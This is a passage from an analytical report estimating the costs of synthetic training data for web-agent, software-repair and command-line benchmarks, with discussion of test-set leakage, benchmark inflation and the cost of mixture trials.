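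Xu and colleagues spent $215.36 on 1,000 attempts, at the $2.50 per million tokens implied by their figures. Judging added $3.10 and rewriting the articles as instructions added $0.89, for a total of $219.35, or $0.22 per attempt. They report a cost of $0.55 per high-quality trajectory, so about 40% of attempts must have produced one.

Yield matters even more than the formula suggests, because failed attempts tend to be long. Gandhi and Neubig recorded 9,504 successes and 17,245 failures. The successes averaged 4 steps and the failures averaged 9, close to the limit of 10, because a lost agent keeps clicking until it runs out of steps. Failures therefore made up 64% of the attempts but 80% of the steps.

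A stronger agent succeeds more often but costs more per step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 63% of its attempts at $0.019 per step, and GPT-4o mini succeeded in about 30% at $0.0008 per step. Excluding the cost of judging, each success cost about $0.14 with Claude and $0.02 with GPT-4o mini. This comparison favors GPT-4o mini, which attempted only tasks that Claude had already shown to be possible.

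In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) raised the yield of long desktop tasks by building them from short subtasks. An agent could complete 52% of the hardest tasks made this way, compared with 11% when a model wrote each task in one go. The agent completes one simple subtask, a model proposes a follow-up from the current screen, and after six subtasks another model summarises the whole chain as a single task. If a subtask only partly succeeds, a model rewrites its description to match what the agent did.

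*AgentHER* (2026) applies the same method to existing trajectories by giving them new task descriptions. With two judges checking the result, each accepted pair of description and trajectory costs $0.0014. At the paper's rates, relabelling all 17,245 of Gandhi and Neubig's failures would cost about $17 and add some 12,000 examples, although many of them might show little more than an agent wandering around a site. The paper's reported training cost of $4.20 is less reliable, because its own figures of 4.4 hours on eight processors at $1.05 an hour each multiply to about $37.

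Filtering by success also limits what the data can cover. *Activity Frames* (2026) points out that synthetic trajectories exist only for tasks the generating agent can complete, so routines that need a login or someone's private data are under-represented.

### What the published prices include

The table compares four projects from 2024 and 2025. Explorer is a dataset from live websites. Its size and number of steps come from a comparison in *AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

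| Project | Environment | Average steps | Cost per kept trajectory | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrek | 127 real websites | 12.1 | $0.55 | Rewriting articles, all attempts, judging |
| Explorer | 49,000 real web pages | 7.7 | $0.28 | Generation, per successful trajectory |
| Go-Browse | WebArena's five sites | 4.1 | $0.10 | Exploration, all attempts, judging |
| AgentSynth | OSWorld's desktop | About 50 | $0.60 | Model fees for steps and checks |

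None of these prices includes staff time or training. AgentTrek's price also excludes the cost of searching 20.8 billion web texts for suitable articles. Gandhi and Neubig's total was $975.57, including $221 for judging. It excludes the cost of the five server nodes that ran for three weeks to collect their data.

Explorer has 94,000 trajectories, so at $0.28 each the dataset cost about $26,000. Wu and colleagues list the cost as $0.15 per trajectory. Both figures could be right if each attempt cost $0.15 and a little over half of the attempts succeeded.

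Xie and colleagues also quote $0.10 per task, because each chain of six subtasks yields six tasks. The first task covers only the first subtask, the second covers the first two, and so on. The tasks overlap heavily, so $0.10 is not the cost of an independent trajectory. They used the tasks to test models, not to train one, so we can't calculate a cost per point gained from their data.

For comparison, they estimated the labour cost of OSWorld's own tasks. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on 412 tasks, or 4.4 hours per task. At wages of $2 to $25 an hour, that is $8.80 to $110 per task. At the $30 an hour assumed above for checking, it would be about $130.

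This comparison overstates the savings from synthetic data, because the students had to design tasks good enough for a benchmark, which is much more work than recording a session. Wu and colleagues give a price of only $0.80 per trajectory for Mind2Web, a dataset in which people demonstrated short tasks on real websites. A fairer comparison for the OSWorld tasks is *SCALECUA* (2026), whose pipeline generates a task, its starting state and a Python program that checks the result. An accepted task cost $0.93 to $1.01, still at most an eighth of the lowest human estimate. That price excludes attempts at the task, which a developer would pay for during RL.

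### Prices in 2026

These projects spent most of their money on tokens, which have become cheaper. If AgentTrek's agent and judge ran at gpt-5-mini's input price of $0.25 per million tokens, a kept trajectory would cost about $0.06 instead of $0.55, assuming the same yield and token count. Using a top model as the teacher would cost far more. *Activity Frames* cites about $1.84 per task for running agents in a large evaluation, which would come to $4.60 per kept trajectory at a 40% yield.

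Not all the prices developers report have fallen. *SAP* (2026), published in September, measured $0.49 per validated trajectory, excluding training, for conversations in which a model calls software tools. These tasks don't involve websites, so the figure isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that developers of newer pipelines spend some of the savings on more careful generation and checking.

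The cheapest trajectories now come from simulated websites. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) uses a language model to generate what the agent would see after each action. Its 2,000 web trajectories cover the same five kinds of site as WebArena and cost $0.02 to $0.05 each, but they average only 3.3 steps.

Wu and colleagues built 29 working websites. For each one, a model writes down every state the site can be in, which actions are possible in each state and what they change. A coding model turns this plan into a real site. A program then searches the plan for sequences of actions that reach a goal, replays them in a browser and discards any that break. This avoids the cost of having an agent explore the sites, so a 22-step trajectory costs $0.04. The sites cost $109 in model fees, or less than $4 each, and the descriptions and reasoning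 for 11,663 trajectories cost $338. Once the sites exist, each additional trajectory costs about $0.03.

### Practising on the test's own sites

Gandhi and Neubig trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on their successful trajectories, which raised its WebArena score from 8.3% to 21.7%. GPT-4o mini scored 19.3%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Training took about 40 hours on eight processors, or $640 at $2 per processor-hour. The data and training together cost about $120 per percentage point gained, compared with $35 for the IFEval recipe.

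They also tested the model on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. It scored 5.3%, and GPT-4o mini scored 9.3%. They don't report a score for the untrained Qwen model, but a score can't be below zero, so the gain on the live sites was at most 5.3 points. With Online-Mind2Web as the held-out set, the Inflation Score is at least 13.4 − 5.3 = 8.1. Part of this reflects the difficulty of the live sites, where GPT-4o mini also got half its WebArena score. However, GPT-4o mini was slightly behind the trained model on WebArena and clearly ahead on the live sites (28 tasks solved against 16), as you would expect if much of the training was specific to WebArena's sites.

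Some of it did carry over to similar sites. Gandhi and Neubig used a model to sort the live websites by their resemblance to WebArena's. On the similar ones, the model they had trained came within one point of GPT-4o mini. On the others, it did worse than NNetNav-7B, a model trained on an older set of WebArena trajectories.

Even within WebArena, the student models' gains depended on which sites their training data covered. NNetNav's data contains a disproportionate number of GitLab tasks and few Reddit tasks. NNetNav-7B scored 19.9% on GitLab, compared with 15.3% for Gandhi and Neubig's model, but trailed it on Reddit, 23.7% to 30.7%.

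Data from many sites seems to give less improvement on any one benchmark. Gandhi and Neubig cite WebArena scores of 16% for an earlier method that explored WebArena's sites and 6% for one that used tutorial articles. *WebSynthesis* (2025) reports a similar result for AgentTrek's broad data. A 7B model trained on 20,000 AgentTrek trajectories solved 11.9% of the test tasks within three tries, while a model trained on about 4,000 simulated trajectories solved 20.2%. The developers of a competing method made this comparison, but it suggests that more trajectories don't make up for a poor match with the test.

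Broad data can still improve performance on unfamiliar sites. Wu and colleagues trained a 7B model on 16,000 steps from their synthetic websites, and it scored 27.4% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of real websites. Scores on both WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web rose as they added synthetic data, which is better evidence of transfer than the single score. However, the synthetic sites imitate well-known ones such as GitHub, so the real sites may not have been entirely unfamiliar to the model. If the 16,000 steps came from whole trajectories of average length, the training set contained about 730 trajectories and would have cost about $130, including the cost of all 29 synthetic sites.

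Go-Browse cost $195 per site. At that rate, covering all 136 sites of Online-Mind2Web would cost about $26,500, about the same as the whole Explorer dataset cost. A developer who wants a higher WebArena score has little reason to pay that much, since WebArena's five sites cost less than $1,000.

### When the judge is wrong

These prices assume that every trajectory the judge accepts is successful. If the judge accepts failed ones, each correct trajectory costs more than the stated price. AgentTrek's judge agreed with human reviewers 84% of the time, and AgentSynth's 88%. Xie and colleagues also altered successful trajectories so that they just missed the goal, for example by saving a file in the wrong folder, and their judge accepted 12% of these.

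The effect on cost depends on which way the judge errs. For AgentTrek, 1,000 attempts cost $219 and produced about 400 accepted trajectories. An accuracy of 84% means about 160 wrong verdicts:

| Kind of error | Correct trajectories among the 400 | Cost per correct trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| The judge only rejects good trajectories | 400 | $0.55 |
| It is wrong equally often about good and bad ones | About 296 | $0.74 |
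| It only passes bad trajectories | 240 | $0.91 |

Xu and colleagues found that their judge was often stricter than the human reviewers, so the true figure is probably in the lower half of this range. In *ANCHOR* (2026), people checked 100 desktop trajectories after automatic verification and agreed with the judge on 87, with most disagreements over borderline cases. If all 100 had passed the judge, the 13 disagreements would raise the cost of a correct trajectory by about 15%. The objection is right that errors raise the price, but they less than double it in each of these cases.

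Checking a trajectory strictly can cost more than generating it. *VeriCUA* (2026) used 150,000 to 208,000 tokens to check one WebArena trajectory, while three ordinary judges together used 25,000 to 61,000 and an entire AgentTrek attempt used 86,000. At $0.25 per million tokens, the stricter check would cost $0.04 to $0.05. A developer could spend less by using it only on trajectories that a cheap judge has already passed.

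Some wrong trajectories may not be worth removing. If an agent finds the right book but reserves it at the wrong branch, the student can still learn from the trajectory how to search, sort and filter. Stricter filtering of trajectories might bring little benefit, as with Chan and colleagues' database queries, though nobody in these projects reports testing this for web tasks.

Wu and colleagues don't use a judge, because their program has access to the exact state of each synthetic site. But a model writes the task description afterwards, from the sequence of actions. Replaying the actions proves that they work, but doesn't check whether the description matches them.

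## Software repair and command-line tasks

Most software projects come with automated tests. A developer who makes training data for software repair can use those tests to verify each trajectory instead of paying for a model to judge it. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark in this format, uses tests in the same way. Its tasks come from real repairs to 12 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the model receives the code from before the repair and a description of the problem, called an issue. It must then write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A program checks that the patched code passes the tests that the original repair fixed and still passes other tests that passed before.

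Most scores in this section are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people selected for clear descriptions and reliable tests.

### Breaking code that works

Few repairs in a project's history can become a task of this kind, because most don't come with both an issue and new tests. Each task also needs a working installation of the project as it was at the time, which takes a lot of manual work. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reversed the process. They installed each project once, in its current version, and then broke it in many ways:

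1. An agent gets up to 100 steps to install the project and run its tests. A person checks the result, and the project stays in if more than 80% of its tests pass.
2. A program or a model inserts a bug.
3. The tests run again. The bug is usable if at least one test that used to pass now fails.
4. A model reads the bug, one failing test and the error output, and writes an issue.

An invented library program could contain this function and test:

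```python
def is_overdue(days_out, loan_days):
    return days_out > loan_days

def test_last_day():
    assert not is_overdue(21, 21)
```

If a program changes `>` to `>=`, the test fails, so the bug is usable. The issue could read, "The system charges me a fine when I return a book on the last day of the loan." The original code is a known correct solution, so nobody has to write one.

Yang and colleagues used five ways of making bugs. The table shows the yield of each, with costs recalculated per usable bug.

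| Method | Yield | Usable bugs | Model fees per usable bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program alters the code | 40.2% | 15,641 | $0 |
| A program combines existing bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | $0 |
| A model inserts a bug on request | 56.0% | 17,887 | $0.007 |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 | $0.11 |
| A model undoes a past change to the project | 33.8% | 2,344 | $0.16 |

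### $1,360 for 50,000 tasks

The dataset has 50,137 tasks from 128 projects and cost $1,360, or about 2.7 cents per task. Creating the bugs cost $1,000, and about 85% of that went to the two most expensive methods, which produced only 13% of the tasks. Installing the projects cost $160, or $1.25 each. The remaining $200 paid for issue text for only 10,000 of the bugs. At the average price of 2.54 cents per issue, text for the other 40,000 would add about $1,020 and raise the cost to 4.7 cents per task.

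The breakdown leaves out processor time for running the tests, which would be at most about 3,300 machine-hours for about 100,000 candidates at up to two minutes each. It also leaves out 20 hours of one researcher's time, which would cost $2,000 at the $100 an hour used earlier. Much of that time went into setting up projects, at about eight minutes each, so more bugs in the same projects would need little extra staff time.

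More expensive bugs didn't clearly make better training data. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 507 trajectories from each of four methods. The student solved 9.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training on undone changes, 8.8% after rewritten functions and 8.6% after bugs made by a program, with margins of under two points. It did clearly worse after training on bugs that a model inserted on request, at 5.7%. The program-made bugs, which were free, were also easier for the teacher, which solved 745 out of 1,000, compared with 557 of the undone changes. In a separate comparison, model-written issues worked about as well as the original ones, with scores of 7.7% and 7.8%.

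### Recording the solutions

The student also needs trajectories that show how to find and repair a bug, and these cost far more than the tasks. Yang and colleagues had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet make 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. They kept 5,016 trajectories, with at most three per task, because too many solutions to easy tasks made the student worse.

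Each attempt had a spending limit of $2, so the total was at most $35,812, or $7.14 per kept trajectory. The true cost was probably lower. A rough estimate is possible from the length of an attempt. Before each step the agent rereads everything that has happened so far, so if each step adds k tokens, an attempt with s steps reads

k + 2k + … + sk = k · s(s + 1)/2

tokens in total. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, recorded successful attempts at SWE-smith tasks that averaged about 39 steps, each adding roughly 500 tokens. That comes to 390,000 tokens per attempt, or about $1 at the $2.50 per million that AgentTrek paid. An attempt with twice as many steps would cost almost four times as much. Providers often charge less for text they have already processed, which would lower these figures, while failed attempts tend to be longer, which would raise them.

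At $1 per attempt, the 17,906 attempts cost about $17,900, which is 13 times the cost of all 50,000 tasks. Yang and colleagues also trained on a smaller set of 500 trajectories from attempts at 1,000 tasks. The table's figures for this set are based on an assumption of one attempt per task. The student in both runs was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which scored 6.8% before training.

| | Smaller set | Full set |
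|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 17,906 |
| Training trajectories | 500 | 5,016 |
| SWE-bench Verified score | 28.2% | 40.2% |
| Cost of attempts at $1 each | $1,000 | $17,900 |
| Cost per point gained | $47 | $536 |

By these figures, the last 12 points cost about $1,400 each. This exaggerates the increase somewhat, because the full set includes attempts made for other comparisons, and the two sets used different teachers. Training adds little to either total. Sonwane and colleagues fine-tuned a model of the same size in 80 processor-hours, or $160 at the rate assumed earlier. Their reinforcement learning run, however, took 3,200 processor-hours.

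The first 21 points were probably cheap because the model, before training, was bad at operating the agent software, which requires it to alternate between short explanations and commands in a fixed form. But Yang and colleagues left all 12 SWE-bench projects out of the training data, so the gain isn't limited to projects the model trained on. By contrast, Gandhi and Neubig trained their web agent on the same sites used in the test.

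Repeating the full run of 17,906 attempts would now cost much less, about $1,750 at gpt-5-mini's input price of $0.25 per million tokens. But most current models have little left to gain on SWE-bench Verified. Three of four small 2026 models in a recent comparison solved 92% to 97% of it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and leaked training data as its reasons for abandoning the benchmark.

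### Harder and more realistic bugs

SWE-smith's bugs mostly come from small changes, typically to a single file, while real bugs often come from larger ones. Sonwane and colleagues therefore asked an agent to invent a new feature for a project and add it without breaking anything. If the new code broke an existing test, they kept the result as a bug. For example, an agent adding loan renewals to a library's software might accidentally break the calculation of fines in another file. The changes that introduced these bugs affected 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for SWE-smith's.

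A student model trained on about 1,200 trajectories from accidental bugs scored 2 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than one trained on about 2,300 from deliberate bugs. The difference is only ten tasks out of 500, but it is averaged over three runs. Even an equal score would be useful, because the accidental-bug set is about half the size.

The saving is smaller than it sounds because the teacher fails more often on harder bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41.4% of the accidental bugs and 54.6% of the bugs an agent inserted deliberately. The smaller set, from accidental bugs, therefore took about 3,000 attempts, 30% fewer than the roughly 4,270 for the larger set. Accidental bugs also cost more to make. If adding a feature takes about as many tokens as solving a task, each try costs around $1 at the prices above, and some features don't break anything.

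A model that writes bugs can reduce that expense. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 13,407 real repairs from 688 projects and reversed them, so each showed how to turn correct code into faulty code. They used a single processor to train a 9-billion-parameter model on the reversed repairs. In a second version, SWE-at-Scale+, the model describes the bug in words and another model makes the change.

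With up to five tries per file, SWE-at-Scale+ produced a usable bug for 94.0% of the files, and the simpler version did so for 72.6%. Under the same conditions, the best result for SWE-smith's function rewriting was 72.2%. After 200 generations per file, 88% of the usable bugs were still unique.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that four current models solved. DeepSWE is a benchmark of longer tasks written by people.

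| Solver | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE | SWE-at-Scale | SWE-at-Scale+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.8 | 54.4 | 48.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.6 | 24.3 | 31.7 | 16.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0 | 63.4 | 42.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 97.0 | 58.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 |

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that their tasks are suitably challenging. But a task can also be hard because its issue text leaves out something the solver needs, and these tests measured difficulty, not what a student learns from the tasks. Three engineers also compared synthetic bugs from SWE-at-Scale+ with real ones from SWE-bench Verified, and in 61.2% of comparisons they chose the synthetic bug as more likely to occur in practice. If the synthetic bugs were indistinguishable from real ones, the engineers should have chosen them about half the time, so they may have been responding to something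 other than realism, such as clearer issue text.

Harder tasks also make successful trajectories more expensive, because a teacher that solves 33% of tasks needs more than twice as many attempts per success as one that solves 80%. They are only worth the extra cost if each trajectory improves the student more than twice as much. BugPilot's result suggests this can happen, but its bugs were easier than these tasks.

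Chen and colleagues inserted the bugs into the same files that the SWE-bench Verified tasks repair. This makes the comparison of difficulty fair, but a developer who trained a model on these bugs would be training it on the test's own code. Their bug-writing model works on any project, so a developer could use it to insert bugs into other projects instead, at no extra cost.

### Command-line tasks

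Terminal-Bench tests a wider range of work. The agent gets an instruction and a computer that it controls by typing commands, and hidden tests check the computer's final state. A made-up task might read, "The library stopped sending overdue notices last week. Find the cause, repair it and send each missing notice once." A developer has no existing project to break, so they have to build the whole situation, including the log files, the faulty script and the tests.

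Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, automated this with a system called TerminalHorizon. It works as follows:

1. A planning agent picks a kind of professional work that the existing tasks don't cover, and a research agent studies documentation, code and issue reports about it.
2. A construction agent writes the instruction, the environment, a reference solution and the hidden tests.
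3. Another agent attempts the task without seeing the solution or the tests.
4. A review compares what that agent did with the work it was meant to do. If the environment made part of the work unnecessary, the construction agent rebuilds it.
5. Once a task passes, a further agent adds requirements that depend on earlier results.

In the library task, the review might find that a log entry identifies the faulty line, so the agent doesn't have to investigate. The construction agent would then remove that entry. A later expansion could require the agent to skip readers who have since returned their books.

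The system made 1,535 tasks. Zou and colleagues recorded two attempts at each with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher, and kept 2,852 of the 3,070 trajectories after filtering. The trajectories averaged 52.8 turns. The same teacher's averages on tasks from nine other projects were between 4 and 16 turns.

Fine-tuning on these trajectories raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 14.2 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 13.9 on version 2.1. It also added 11.7 points on AutomationBench and 11.3 on VitaBench, which both test agents on everyday work. With AutomationBench as the held-out set, the Inflation Score is 14.2 − 11.7 = 2.5, compared with at least 8.1 for Gandhi and Neubig's web agent and 20.4 for the rewritten murder mysteries. The model improved on all 12 benchmarks that Zou and colleagues used, including tests of general reasoning.

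This dataset shows the broadest transfer of any so far in this report, but it is also the least targeted. It matches Terminal-Bench's format while covering 25 professional fields. The student may also have learned general habits from a stronger teacher, such as checking its work, and it could have learned these from long trajectories in another format. Training the same student on trajectories of equal length from a different kind of task would separate the effect of the format from the effect of these habits.

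Zou and colleagues checked the data for overlap with the benchmarks before training, though such checks can miss reworded tasks. The gains on AutomationBench and VitaBench make copying a less likely explanation, because copied Terminal-Bench tasks would help little there.

The paper gives no price for the dataset. If each turn adds 500 tokens, as in the software tasks, the model reads about 715,000 tokens in a 53-turn attempt and 2.2 billion across all 3,070 attempts. That would cost $550 at $0.25 per million tokens or $5,500 at $2.50, which is $39 to $387 per point on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Building the tasks probably cost more. If research, construction and repeated test runs used as many tokens as ten attempts per task, the tasks would cost five times as much as the trajectories. In SWE-smith, the trajectories cost more than the tasks, which were nearly free because the software already existed.

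The number of training trajectories poorly predicts a model's score. In a comparison by Zou and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 50,700 trajectories from one earlier project scored 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 3,300 from another scored 19.3%. The second model's larger size accounts for some of this, but probably doesn't fully explain how it matched the first with about a fifteenth of the data.

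### DeepSWE

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. In May the startup Datacurve published its own benchmark, DeepSWE, and criticised SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve's audit found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. Datacurve has an interest in this comparison, and the audit relied on a language model's judgements.

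DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects. Epoch AI describes the tasks as written from scratch and never added to the projects, so their solutions weren't already on the web. People wrote the tests by hand to check what the code does rather than how the agent wrote it. The reference solutions add 668 lines on average, compared with 120 in SWE-Bench Pro. The first scores ranged from 70% for GPT-5.5 down to zero, with Kimi K2.6 at 24%. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) removed some unreliable tests in June but changed the scores very little.

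*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis soon replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its general and coding indexes. This made a high DeepSWE score more valuable.

Trajectories for tasks this long are expensive. The median attempt cost $5.80 with GPT-5.5 and $3.30 with GPT-5.4, which solved 56% of the tasks. If the average costs equaled those medians, a successful trajectory cost about $8.30 with GPT-5.5 or $5.90 with GPT-5.4, so 1,000 of them would have cost $5,900 to $8,300 in May. The developer would also need 1,000 suitable tasks. Tasks made by inserting bugs are a poor substitute, even when they are equally hard, because DeepSWE involves little bug-hunting and mostly requires the agent to write a lot of new code.

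Anyone could also get successful solutions to the test tasks for free and train on them, because Datacurve published the full dataset and every agent's trajectories. That would be test-set leakage, and writing the tasks from scratch doesn't prevent it after they are published.

### What the altered tasks show

By autumn, newer models scored much higher on DeepSWE. In the *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* replication, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 83.8% of its attempts at 89 of the tasks. About five months earlier, Kimi K2.6 had scored 24% on the full set. General progress, targeted data and leaked tasks could each have contributed to such a rise.

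MaxxBench (Lo and Lo, October 2026) alters those 89 tasks, for example by requiring lower-case file names, and changes the hidden tests to match. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 15.8 points lower on the altered tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13.3 points lower. The replication used four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. If attempts were independent, each drop would have a standard error of about 4 points. Attempts at the same task aren't fully independent, but drops this large are still unlikely to be due to chance.

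The altered tasks may be harder for every model, because even an agent that has never seen the original can get the extra requirement wrong. If agents overlooked or mishandled that requirement 18% of the time and otherwise did as well as before, DeepSeek's score would fall from 75.8% to 62.2%, and Kimi's from 83.8% to 68.7%. Both drops are within a percentage point of the actual ones, so familiarity with the original tasks isn't needed to explain them. An 18% failure rate is plausible, since Datacurve found that Claude models often missed one part of a multi-part request.

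The replication covers only two models, both newer than DeepSWE. Testing an older model on MaxxBench would help to show how much of DeepSeek's drop comes from extra difficulty. GPT-5.5 is a good candidate because Datacurve tested it on DeepSWE for the launch, before the tasks were public. If GPT-5.5 also lost about 13 points, extra difficulty would explain most of the drop. If it lost only 2, about 11 points of DeepSeek's drop would need another explanation. Lo and Lo found sharp drops for many agents, which fits extra difficulty as well as it fits widespread training for the test.

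Even if only newer models showed a drop, it wouldn't reveal what data their developers used. The developers could have bought thousands of synthetic tasks in the DeepSWE format, trained on Datacurve's published trajectories, or used ordinary code from the same 91 projects. These options cost anywhere from nothing to thousands of dollars, so we can't estimate what a developer spent from the drop.

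Evidence that a model knows specific test content is more informative. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden tests, which it had not been given, in 9 of 63 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, while its predecessor did so in one. This suggests leakage, though an automatic judge counted these cases.

Results on newer tests suggest that both models also have real coding ability. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report from October 2026, gives scores for FrontierCode 2.0. In this test, the maintainers of real projects decide whether they would accept a model's changes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5%, about level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. But on the overall index, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis moved 60% of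 the weight to private questions or hidden answers. The new version also gives more weight to long agent tasks, so the gap could have grown because open-weight models are weaker at those tasks, as well as because familiar questions were removed.

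## How the cost grows across a whole suite

Developers usually want to raise scores across a whole suite, which can include both cheap and expensive formats. The table compares the six kinds of test covered above. Its costs exclude staff time and training the student model, except where noted.

| Test format | Set-up work | Cost per usable example | Examples used | Verifier | Transfer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
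| Arithmetic word problems | Prompts, or about $17 of staff time per template | $0.0003 to $0.0013 | 240,000 to 12.3 million | Program compares a number | Partial, with lower scores on rewritten problems |
| Checkable instructions | One Python function per type of instruction | Prompts almost free, RL training $0.004 to $0.006 | 60,000 to 100,000 | Python functions | To new types of instruction, seldom to the quality of answers |
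| Multiple-choice questions | One prompt and some source texts | $0.0003 to $0.002 | 1,000 to 3.5 million | Source text or a second model | To other lettered tests, none to TriviaQA |
| Rewritten puzzles and short programs | The test items themselves | $0.007 for a mystery | Rewrites of 125 to 500 test items | Original answer or test cases | Mysteries: only within the benchmark. Programs: to a related test |
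| Website tasks | Exploring or building the sites | $0.02 to $0.60 | 9,504 for WebArena | A model as judge | Much smaller gain on live sites |
| Software repair | $1.25 and eight minutes of staff time per project | About $3.60 | 5,016 | The project's own tests | To projects left out of training |

Command-line tasks are a partial exception to the last row. They cost roughly $1 to $12 per usable trajectory, including the estimated cost of building the tasks, and they showed the broadest transfer.

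### What makes a format expensive

A usable software-repair trajectory costs about 2,700 times as much as a usable word problem from MetaMath ($3.57 compared with $0.0013). Most of the difference comes from length, since a software attempt takes about 390,000 tokens, 780 times as many as the 500 for a word problem. The teacher also fails more often on software tasks. Yang and colleagues kept 28% of their attempts, while 76% of MetaMath's rephrased problems passed the check, which adds a factor of 2.7. A slightly higher price per token accounts for the rest.

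Automatic marking matters most when examples are cheap to generate. A person paid $30 an hour who spends one minute checking a candidate adds $0.50 to its cost, which is 500 times the price of generating a word problem but half the price of a software attempt. Without a program to mark answers, a developer can keep a cheap format cheap only by trusting a second model to mark them or by skipping the check.

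More varied formats need more set-up. IFEval needs only 25 short functions, and all the MuSR mysteries follow one rule, but exploring the 136 websites of Online-Mind2Web would cost about $26,500.

The last factor is how often a teacher model can solve the tasks. A teacher that succeeds 1% of the time needs, on average, a hundred attempts for each usable solution. Developers can partly avoid this problem by starting from the solution. For example, a program can break working code or search a simulated website for a route to a goal. If no teacher can solve a task and it can't be built from a solution, the developer has to pay human experts.

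### A formula for K components

For a suite of K components, the formula for a single format becomes

C(K) = S + (C₁ − R₁) + (C₂ − R₂) + … + (C_K − R_K) + M · T(K)

where:

- S is the shared set-up, such as training code and tools for calling a teacher model.
- C₁ to C_K are the components' own costs, each from the single-format formula.
- R₁ to R_K are the parts of those costs that earlier work already covers.
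- M is the cost of one trial on a mixture of datasets, and T(K) is the number of trials.

Developers run the trials because data that raises one score can lower another. We can estimate M from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes small trials of 10 billion tokens each. Its 7-billion-parameter model trained at 7,700 tokens per second per processor, so a 10-billion-token trial with a model of that size takes about 361 processor-hours, or $720 at $2 per processor-hour.

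The other numbers in this example are assumptions. S is $8,000, or two weeks of an engineer's time. Ten components belong to five families of similar tests, and fifty belong to ten families. The first component in each family costs $5,000, which covers another week of the engineer's time and $1,000 for data, training and a trial of that dataset alone. Each later component costs only $1,000 because the developer reuses the prompts and verifier.

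| | 10 components | 50 components |
|---|---|---|
| Shared set-up | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Own costs without reuse | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Saved by reuse | −$20,000 | −$160,000 |
| Total before mixture trials | $38,000 | $98,000 |
| Trials of every pair | 45 trials, $32,400 | 1,225 trials, $882,000 |
| Total with every pair | $70,400 | $980,000 |

The components' own costs grow in proportion to their number, K. With reuse, a suite of fifty components costs only 2.6 times as much as a suite of ten before the mixture trials. The number of pairs grows much faster, because K components form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. If the developer tests every pair, the suite of fifty costs 14 times as much as the suite of ten. The tenth component adds nine trials, or about $6,500, and the fiftieth adds 49, or about $35,300.

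### Cheaper ways to test a mixture

Testing every pair is a worst case. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, studied a cheaper method, which Ai2 used for Olmo 3's first stage of training. They train many small models on different mixtures of data and measure each model's loss on every task, meaning how unlikely the model finds the correct answer. They then fit an equation to the results for each task:

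predicted loss = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a_Kp_K)

Here p₁ to p_K are the shares of the K kinds of data in the mixture, and the other letters are numbers to estimate. A program then searches for the shares with the lowest average predicted loss. Each task has K + 1 unknowns, so the method needs at least K + 1 small models. With 6, 12, 18 and 24 kinds of data, Chen, Murray and colleagues found that about 3(K + 1) small models were enough to get close to the best mixture they knew of. Some earlier researchers had assumed the number of models would grow with the square of K.

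By this rule, ten components need 33 runs and fifty need 153. The models in these runs had only 30 million parameters and were trained on 3 billion tokens. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so each run needs about 1/780 of the computation of the $720 trial and costs about $1. Even if small models use processors ten times less efficiently, 153 runs would cost about $1,500, compared with about $110,000 at $720 each. The ranking of mixtures at 30 million parameters had a correlation of about 0.9 with the ranking at 1 billion.

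This result may not fully apply to targeted synthetic data. The main experiments mixed web pages on 24 topics, and the equation has no separate term for each pair of datasets, so it may not predict when two datasets harm each other in an unusual way. The developer would still need a few full-sized trials of the final mixture.

### Fifty exam subjects or ten formats

The number of benchmarks in a suite is a poor predictor of what its training data will cost. If a suite has fifty exams in different subjects, all with four lettered options, a developer needs only one prompt and one marking program. At Nvidia's estimated $0.91 per thousand questions with explanations, 10,000 questions on each subject would cost $455 in total. One engineer-week and about $15 of training bring the total to about $4,500, or $90 per subject. The developer may not need to spend even this much, since Dominguez-Olmedo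 and colleagues removed the newer models' lead on MMLU with questions that were mostly about reading comprehension.

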